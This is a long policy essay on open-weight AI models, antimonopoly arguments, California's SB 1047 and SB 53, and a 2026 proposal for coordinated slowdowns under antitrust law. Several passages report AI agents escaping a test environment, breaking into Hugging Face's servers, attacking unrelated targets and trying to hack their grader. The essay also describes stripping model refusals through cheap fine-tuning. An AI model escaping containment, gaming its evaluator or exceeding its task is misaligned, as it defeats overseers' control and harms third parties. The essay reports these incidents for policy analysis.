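Y Combinator had already asked Washington for much the same things. In *Why YC went to DC*, its head, Tan (2024), described meeting leaders of both parties and White House officials and asking them to favor open models, stop the largest platforms from promoting their own products over competitors', and end non-compete clauses. He warned that closing off AI development would put more power in fewer hands. He and Khan differed most clearly over misuse. Tan wrote that worries about bad actors had "so far proven to be overblown", but seven weeks later Khan told his founders that the risk was serious. Tan also had a commercial interest in open models, since almost all of the 500 or more companies that Y Combinator expected to fund that year had something to do with AI, and free models would lower their costs.

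Vance's main complaint was left-wing bias. In a March 2024 interview on Fox News, he called Google "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" and accused it of forcing left-wing bias on the country, according to Roll Call. That month he wrote on X that such bias was one of the biggest risks of AI and that open source was the solution. At a Senate hearing in July, he also warned of regulatory capture, saying that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", it would help those companies and not consumers. Enthusiasts circulated the line about open source along with his hearing remarks, but VentureBeat couldn't find it in the transcript.

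Open weights partly address political bias. If a model gives slanted answers and its weights are public, someone else can retrain it and release a different version. But many people will use whatever model comes with their phone or search engine, and retraining can add bias as easily as remove it. As with the social networks' moderation policies, Google could also have satisfied Vance by changing its model's answers, which would not have helped a startup worried about Google's prices.

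Support for open models wasn't yet partisan. Five days after Khan's speech, Biden's White House said it saw no need to restrict them for now (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*). The fight that summer was over California's safety bill SB 1047, which opponents said would discourage developers from publishing weights.

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, went further. Part of its case for open models resembles Khan's, since it points out that startups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider". It also mentions businesses and agencies with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics who need a model's weights for rigorous experiments. Unlike Khan, the plan also argues that open models could become global standards in business and research, so America needs leading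 ones "founded on American values".

Khan and the plan also both identified access to computing power as an obstacle. According to the plan, anyone who needs a lot of it must often sign a long-term contract with a giant cloud provider, which most academics and many startups can't afford. Khan's FTC had responded by investigating those providers' partnerships with AI developers. The plan instead proposes a financial market where buyers could purchase computing power for immediate or future delivery, as they do with commodities. It lets developers decide whether to publish their weights. It addresses Vance's complaint separately, by telling agencies to buy only from developers whose language models are "free from top-down ideological bias", whether the models are open or closed.

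Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist*, noticed the same tension in Vance's views. Vance wanted light regulation so that America would stay ahead of China, but Chinese developers were already copying open American models.

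### The safety objection

The safety movement's main worry is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and none of these arguments addresses it. When people misuse a closed model, its developer can examine their requests, ban their accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives a recent example. The export controls of June 2026 applied only to foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both worldwide. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because copies are on computers it has no access to.

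Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network. Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, using a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer had reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

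The committee also described break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins make Tan's 2024 judgment that such worries were overblown look much weaker, although an attacker with other tools might also have succeeded.

In March 2024, the investors Vinod Khosla, who had put money into OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen argued about open-source AI. The headline question in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) was "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" The comparison overstated the danger of 2024's models, and Khosla had a financial reason to prefer closed ones. It fits better now that some open models can carry out serious cyberattacks.

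Defenders of open models reply that closed developers lose control of their models too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the free-market blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) said the leading companies should show that they can contain their own models before asking government to restrict everyone else's. He also argued that open models may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices from phishing and intrusion, since a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model can't do that. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from Zhipu, to respond to the break-in, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

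The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that closed developers aren't reliably careful. It doesn't answer the point about recall, because OpenAI could still shut its models down. The argument about defense is stronger, but it depends on timing. If attackers and defenders get a capable model on the same day, the defenders have to fix flaws faster than the attackers can exploit them. Anthropic gave defenders about five months before an open model caught up by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. That head start was valuable, but it couldn't have lasted much longer, since no American safety rule would have stopped Zhipu from publishing its weights.

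### Restrictive licenses and free models from dominant firms

Khan, the populists and the libertarians can all support a small American developer that publishes its weights without conditions. They are less likely to agree if an American company publishes a model under a license that forbids using it in products that compete with the company's own. Khan would object because the license excludes the startups she hopes to help. The Action Plan leaves the terms of release to the developer, and a libertarian would probably regard the license as an ordinary contract. People who worry mainly about political bias might also accept it, as long as users can retrain the model. Khan could more easily accept a license that forbade dangerous uses, but a criminal with the weights could ignore it, and it would still be unclear who pays for the resulting harm.

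They would also disagree about a dominant firm that gives its model away, as Nvidia does with its Nemotron models. Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it gains whenever another company runs an open model on them. Making one product cheap so that customers buy more of another that goes with it is known as commoditizing a complement. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026.

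Stout treats this as normal competition. He points out that Linux copied many functions of Windows, and the profits moved to phones, cloud computing and other products built on Linux. Antimonopolists have more reason to worry, because free models from Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, could drive out developers who need to charge for theirs and make everyone more dependent on its chips. An enforcer who looked only at prices would find it hard to object. But if the government discouraged companies like Nvidia from giving models away, it would remove one of the few kinds of American developer that can afford to do so.

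### The dispute over Chinese open models

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful and apparently cheap model in January 2025, Khan (2025) used it as evidence against America's technology giants in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*. She called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine", warning that an industry without enough competition becomes vulnerable. She proposed "promoting competition at home", according to The Week's *It should be no surprise*. Brookings developed the same argument, observing that DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their breakthroughs as startups, not as national champions.

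Kimi K3 caused a sharper dispute in July 2026. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that developers have less reason to invest in a frontier model if a free one will soon match it. He also predicted that a world dominated by open models would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. According to *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* (Сизов, 2026), he had suggested that the government create regulatory fear and doubt around the new models. He soon withdrew his claims that this was the best strategy and that open models necessarily slow progress.

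Stout answered that free software has existed for decades without leading to communism or a collapse in investment. In Stout's view, customers will pay for the best model if they still want it, and if they don't, its developer has no right to their money. This argument seems right for established products but less certain for frontier models, which cost billions to train and may have only a few months to earn that back before a free model catches up.

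Sizov also relays an Axios report that the administration was considering a ban on K3 and other advanced Chinese models at the request of leading American developers. If the report is accurate, the charge of regulatory capture fits this request better than most safety rules, since the companies wanted government to remove a cheaper competitor. Stout, a free-market advocate, warned that a ban would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat", an objection antimonopolists would share. The companies' motives are a good reason to demand independent evidence about the safety of Chinese models, though they don't show that the models are safe.

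The administration's own complaint was mostly about theft. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that on July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions were possible. Stout replied that the alleged wrongdoing was evading detection on Anthropic's API and using export-controlled chips, and that banning open weights would prevent neither. He wanted companies to protect their own APIs. Anthropic announced new defenses in October, and Zhou reports its estimate that they let outsiders extract 90 to 99 percent less of its models' reasoning.

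A ban would also be hard to enforce. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a listed company, but as Stout explains, it doesn't stop Americans from downloading files the company has published. The main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government has more control over its own purchases. In October two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, including any software built on them. If the bill passed, an American startup that used a Chinese model to save money could lose the government as a customer.

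#### Dependence on Chinese developers

The strongest argument against relying on Chinese models resembles Khan's warning about companies that start out open and later restrict access. The House Committee on Homeland Security compares the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. The committee reports that Chinese developers are losing large sums by charging low prices, with support from state funds and subsidized computing power. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

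Stout doubted in July that a company giving models away could ever raise prices enough to recover its losses. The new licenses suggest one way, since a developer can charge for each new version, though it can't take back the old one. That permanence alarms the safety movement, but it also protects customers, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. The company would fall behind competitors with newer models, and switching could take months, but it wouldn't suddenly lose service.

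The committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, also argues that the country needs its own open models, and he thinks the leading American developers will be fine. Khan and the drafters of the Action Plan could both agree, but they would still have to decide who pays for the training. China uses state money, which a libertarian would reject, and Khan would have reasons to distrust models paid for by Nvidia or Meta.

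#### The White House's position

By late November 2026 the administration had neither banned Chinese models nor done much to promote American ones. Its August strategy for national security technology lists 15 critical areas, including cryptocurrency, but Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. A separate AI plan was still to come.

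The White House also left American open-weight models out of the voluntary testing framework it showed to companies on August 4, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The framework covers closed American models with the most advanced abilities in cyberattack and defense, though officials may review an open model later if it represents a breakthrough. The exemption spares small developers a burden, as Little Tech would want. The safety movement probably sees it as backward, because testing before release is most useful for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

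In November officials were considering a milder measure against Chinese models. Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese ones only through American providers. Two months earlier, Reuters had found an Alibaba model on a US government website, where it was helping the public search proposed federal regulations.

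## The opposition to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers. Investors in startups said it would protect the largest AI companies, yet Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it too. At the end of August the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

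### What the final bill required

The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. In June, analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that computing power. The bill also covered a new version of such a model if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, except for inflation adjustments.

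Before training began, the developer would have needed to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, not those other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

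The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook.

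The bill let the state's attorney general sue for damages and court orders, and seek a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. These penalties grow with the size of the model, but the bill also imposed fixed compliance costs of the kind that worry startups, including those of a yearly independent audit and of reporting any safety incident within 72 hours.

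#### The amendments

Many of the best-known objections concern earlier versions of the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes Wiener made after talking to companies, academics and open-source developers. Its author, Nathan Calvin, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

| Provision | June 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
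| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Fine-tuning someone else's covered model | Duties above 3 × 10^25 operations | Duties only if the computing also cost over $10 million |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
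| Prices | Public, uniform price schedules | No requirement |

Most of these changes made the bill milder, but they also moved the audits earlier and required developers to publish their safety protocols, with some redactions. The last row matters most for the argument about monopoly, because no other clause dealt so directly with the power that owners of models or data centers have over the startups that rent from them. Until August, the bill required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and forbade them to discriminate unlawfully between customers. Calvin says Wiener dropped this clause after both startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences.

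### The opponents

Y Combinator organized the first big protest by startups. In June, more than 140 founders signed its letter warning that the bill could make it harder for California to keep its AI talent, and Y Combinator's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called the letter "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The founders also argued that the bill could "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

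Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He argued that nobody had defined what counts toward the cost of training, and that large companies with many lawyers and lobbyists would get to shape the definition. He wanted people who misuse models to be liable, but not the developers. His complaint about definitions was weak even in June, because the bill counted only computing power, priced at market rates, and not researchers' salaries or the cost of data.

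In an August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the $100 million threshold was largely meaningless because several of the firm's own startups had raised well over that amount to train models. The letter also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would triple within a year. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models had reached it in their original training, for which the threshold was more than three times as high. The firm's objection to certification was stronger, because a large company has lawyers on staff to decide which risks an executive must disclose under penalty of perjury, while a startup has to pay outside counsel. Wiener removed the perjury clause two weeks after the letter.

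The large developers complained mostly that the bill would hurt innovation and make California a less attractive place to do business. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google claimed the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta claimed it would deter innovation. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI warned businesses might leave. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and "untenable liability risks". By June, the registered opponents included associations with no obvious stake in frontier models, such as the one for California's land title companies.

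Meta also had a more specific objection. Its deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Democrats in Congress had a similar worry. In an August letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to comment on this one. House Science Committee Democrats later wrote to the speaker of the Assembly, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and the available tests significantly underdeveloped. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represents San Francisco, urged Newsom not to sign.

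The state of the science was a serious problem for the bill, but it is a stronger argument against a law that prescribes particular tests. Under SB 1047, developers would have written their own protocols, and a court judging whether a company took reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of its competitors. This flexibility would have left companies unsure whether their tests were good enough until something went wrong.

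On the right, free-market and conservative institutes argued against the bill. The R Street Institute opposed it, and the Foundation for American Innovation called its enforcement "chillingly vague", according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, compared the perjury clause to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* warned that such laws threatened American dominance in AI, but it also described an opportunity for Texas, which would welcome the companies California drove out.

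A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) raised a subtler problem with the thresholds. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $120 million, so the bill covers it. If computing prices then halve, a competitor can repeat the same training for $60 million and escape the bill, while the first company remains covered. The coalition called this "nonsensical". It was right that, for a model of a given size, falling prices would take later developers out of the bill's scope, because a covered model had to exceed both the computing and the cost thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz feared the opposite, that technical progress would bring more and more startups under the bill. If the coalition's reading holds, the bill burdened whoever reached the frontier first and spared those who followed at lower cost, which would make it a poor way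 to protect incumbents.

Academics and open-source groups worried more about access to models. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, thought the bill "might protect the Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The article also noted that her institute receives money from companies including Google and IBM. Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the bill was not one of the sensible proposals for regulating AI. Mozilla (2024), with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals and asked for changes to protect open-source developers.

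### The supporters, and where antimonopolists stood

Two of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, belonged to the safety movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported the bill. By June, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and the progressive group Indivisible had registered their support, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, would support the bill only if Senator Scott Wiener amended it. Hollywood actors later backed the bill too. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener credited a coalition that reached "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists".

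Among the developers, Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so his support was consistent with his earlier position. It also suited xAI, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Anthropic moved toward supporting the bill late, and only partly. After the August amendments, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

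The third sponsor was Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of the progressive Economic Security Project. It has the best claim to speak for antimonopolists in the fight over SB 1047. Its director, Teri Olle, wanted everyone to benefit from AI, not only "a few powerful tech companies" (Economic Security California Action, 2024). The group cared particularly about CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have planned for researchers and startups who can't afford their own. When Wiener introduced the bill, the group contrasted AI built to serve the public with AI built "to achieve market dominance".

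Olle praised the bill's preventive safety measures in their own right, and after the veto she called the bill the country's most promising opportunity to put guardrails around AI. Her statements suggest that the group did more than tolerate the safety rules in exchange for CalCompute. However, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account by a supporter in the safety movement, calls the group a "generic progressive nonprofit" and guesses that somebody made a deal to combine its wishes with the movement's.

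The antimonopolist group most involved in SB 1047 sided with the safety movement, as did a large union, but one group's position doesn't show what Lina Khan or other antimonopolists thought of the bill. Khan's July speech to Y Combinator's founders, during the debate over the bill, gave opponents a good argument for protecting open models, but not one against making large developers test their products. The opposition crossed party lines, but mainly by combining investors, large technology companies and free-market institutes with Democrats in Congress who had close ties to California's technology industry or its oversight. That coalition poorly fits the description of a left–right alliance against concentrated power.

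### Would the bill have served the largest developers?

Astral Codex Ten treats opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google as refuting the charge of regulatory capture, because the bill was supposed to serve those companies. Their opposition is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that large companies wanted the bill and used the safety movement to get it. OpenAI's opposition is especially hard for its critics to explain. Sarah Myers West had observed that the company asks for rules that only future models would trigger, yet it opposed SB 1047, which had such a threshold.

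A good reply is that a rule can hurt small companies more than large ones even if the large ones dislike it. Suppose a law costs a leading developer $30 million a year but brings it $10 million in profit from customers its weaker rivals lose. The leader is $20 million worse off and will lobby against the law. The rivals are worse off too, and the market may end up more concentrated. On this view, Google's opposition shows only that Google expected to lose more from the bill than it gained, which doesn't refute Little Tech's complaint about lawyers. A company might also oppose a state law because it hopes for a federal one it could influence more.

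The reply works only if the bill burdened startups in some way, and the final version burdened few of them directly. A startup that spent $2 million adapting a covered model would have had no duties under the bill. The burden would more likely have reached startups through the supply of open-weight models, because the original developer stayed responsible for versions that other people made with less fine-tuning than the threshold. The committee's analysts, who favored the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything people might do to it below that threshold. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked figures put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet the threshold for fine-tuning was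 nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model.

The August amendments reduced this problem but didn't remove it. They required only reasonable care and limited the developer's responsibility to harms that its model had materially enabled. But Meta, unlike the developer of a closed model, still could not control what people did with its weights once it had published them. If Meta had responded by keeping its best models closed, startups that relied on them would have had to rent models from another company. This is the most convincing argument that SB 1047 would have helped some large companies, and it explains Li's worry better than legal costs do. On this argument, though, the bill favored closed developers over open ones, so Meta would have lost despite its size. Google and OpenAI stood to gain but opposed the bill anyway.

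Critics could also point to Anthropic's lukewarm endorsement, which came only after Wiener had amended the bill and looks a little like a company shaping its own regulation. But the same amendments removed the perjury clause and the new regulator that Andreessen Horowitz had complained about, and added a $10 million threshold that spared most startups from duties when they fine-tuned a model. Lobbying for changes to a bill isn't regulatory capture. If it were, both companies would be guilty of it.

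### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main reason, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that the bill regulated models by their cost and size instead of the risks of a system. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also worried that the bill could slow innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) focused on his argument about a false sense of security.

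Little Tech claimed some of the credit for Newsom's veto. Lowe had held an event about the bill, and on September 26 he got Garry Tan to send Newsom a letter asking for a veto. Newsom's explanation contained many of the concerns raised at the event, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024), and Lowe said he liked to think "we had a big impact". Google, Meta and OpenAI had also been pressing for a veto, so it is hard to know whose lobbying mattered. Lowe usually complains that the largest companies misrepresent startups, but on this bill the startups' representatives wanted the same outcome as those companies.

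Newsom's reasoning should have worried startups, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law based on risk would reach companies that SB 1047 exempted. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that Newsom could have raised these points in time to amend it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the bill's safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

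Olle blamed the veto on "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Critics on the left often call this kind of influence regulatory capture. The evidence for her explanation is circumstantial, since Newsom may have believed what he wrote in his veto message, but it is at least as good as the evidence that large companies were behind the bill.

### SB 53 and Sacks's accusation

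After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice on frontier models. Wiener drew on their work for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the Economic Security Project, whose California branch sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, the new law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

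Late changes weakened SB 53 further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, required actual harm for some kinds of incident to be reportable, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of models they use only internally. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation involving a $1 billion model could have reached $100 million.

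This time Anthropic clearly endorsed the bill, on September 8, before it became law. Anthropic (2025) preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones but argued that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The bill's supporters again included labor and civil-society groups as well as the safety movement.

On October 14, David Sacks replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of a "regulatory capture strategy". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rebutted the charge and stressed what he had in common with JD Vance, according to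 Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman sided with Anthropic.

The history of California's two bills doesn't support Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible. Safety groups and a progressive nonprofit sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic approved of it only after the August amendments. The company endorsed SB 53 much more firmly, but that law grew out of Senator Scott Wiener's work on SB 1047 and the governor's own group of experts. Sacks would have had a stronger case for a narrower argument, that a law like SB 53 requires less change from a company that already keeps voluntary safety commitments than from its less careful competitors. Wiener himself described SB 53 as writing the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field.

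But those competitors are mostly other large developers, because the law's main duties fall on the largest companies. Anthropic may well have wanted to stop OpenAI, Google and Meta from abandoning promises that it meant to keep. That would serve its commercial interest but do little to keep startups out of the market. Anthropic found the law easy to follow. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

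## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption to slow AI development

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI developers agree on limits to how fast they improve their models. This would require competitors to coordinate, unlike SB 53, whose duties each large developer can carry out alone. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help. By September 15, David Sacks, two Republican senators, the chairman of the FTC and a progressive magazine had all attacked the idea. They disagree about much else in AI policy, but all of them suspected that the largest AI companies wanted protection from competition.

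### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains somebody, so courts usually apply the *rule of reason* and weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are so often harmful that courts condemn them *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. These include price-fixing, which is the best known, and agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

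Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applied these rules to AI in June. Anthropic had just said, in an essay about AI systems that build their own successors, that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. If three developers agreed in writing not to release anything more capable than their current models until July, their customers would keep paying for the old models, and none of the three would have to cut its price because a rival had released something better. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to withhold a product, and under the per se rule it wouldn't consider whether they had a good reason.

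The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. There is little risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but much more if the companies sign a contract with one another. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

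An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and some penalty for cheating. A plaintiff would use these features to prove that the companies had an agreement and to show what it required, so a better-designed pause would be harder to defend in court.

AI developers could ask a court to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes on limits to output. The case concerned colleges that restricted television broadcasts of their football games. The Court reasoned that teams need some shared rules to have a sport to sell, but it still struck down the restrictions. AI developers can sell models without shared rules, so the case gives them little help.

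A safety defense has also failed before. An association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price because it believed that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But bad engineering also endangers people who never hired the engineer, such as drivers crossing a badly designed bridge, so the developers would be relying mainly on the size of the danger.

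Even a fair chance of winning an antitrust suit may not satisfy a company's lawyers, because a successful plaintiff collects three times the damages. If 10 million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month for a year because of a pause, the damages would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. Customers and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal agencies choose not to. A promise from the FTC not to sue would therefore not protect the companies from those suits, which is why a company might want Congress to pass an exemption.

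### Why one company may not want to slow down alone

Felstead and Anthropic both make the usual objection that a company slowing down alone lets its rivals take the lead. Anthropic wrote in its essay that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused, and none could be confident that the others would.

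In a hypothetical market with two companies, each earns $10 billion if both race to build better models. If both slow down, each earns $9 billion and also values the lower risk of catastrophe at $3 billion, for a total of $12 billion. A company that slows down alone loses customers and earns $4 billion, while its rival earns $14 billion. The world is no safer in that case, because the rival builds the dangerous model anyway.

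| One company's choice | Its payoff if the rival slows | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $12 billion | $4 billion |
| Race | $14 billion | $10 billion |
| Race, with $5 billion in expected legal liability | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| Race, with $7 billion in expected legal liability | $7 billion | $3 billion |

Without liability, each company earns more by racing, no matter what its rival does, so both race and earn $10 billion instead of the $12 billion they would earn if both slowed down. A binding agreement would solve this, and so would a large enough penalty for racing. With $5 billion in expected liability for racing, a company slows down if it trusts its rival to slow down too. With $7 billion, it slows down regardless. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the argument for an exemption assumes lawsuits and lost customers don't already make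 racing expensive enough.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He gave two reasons why it now made sense. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

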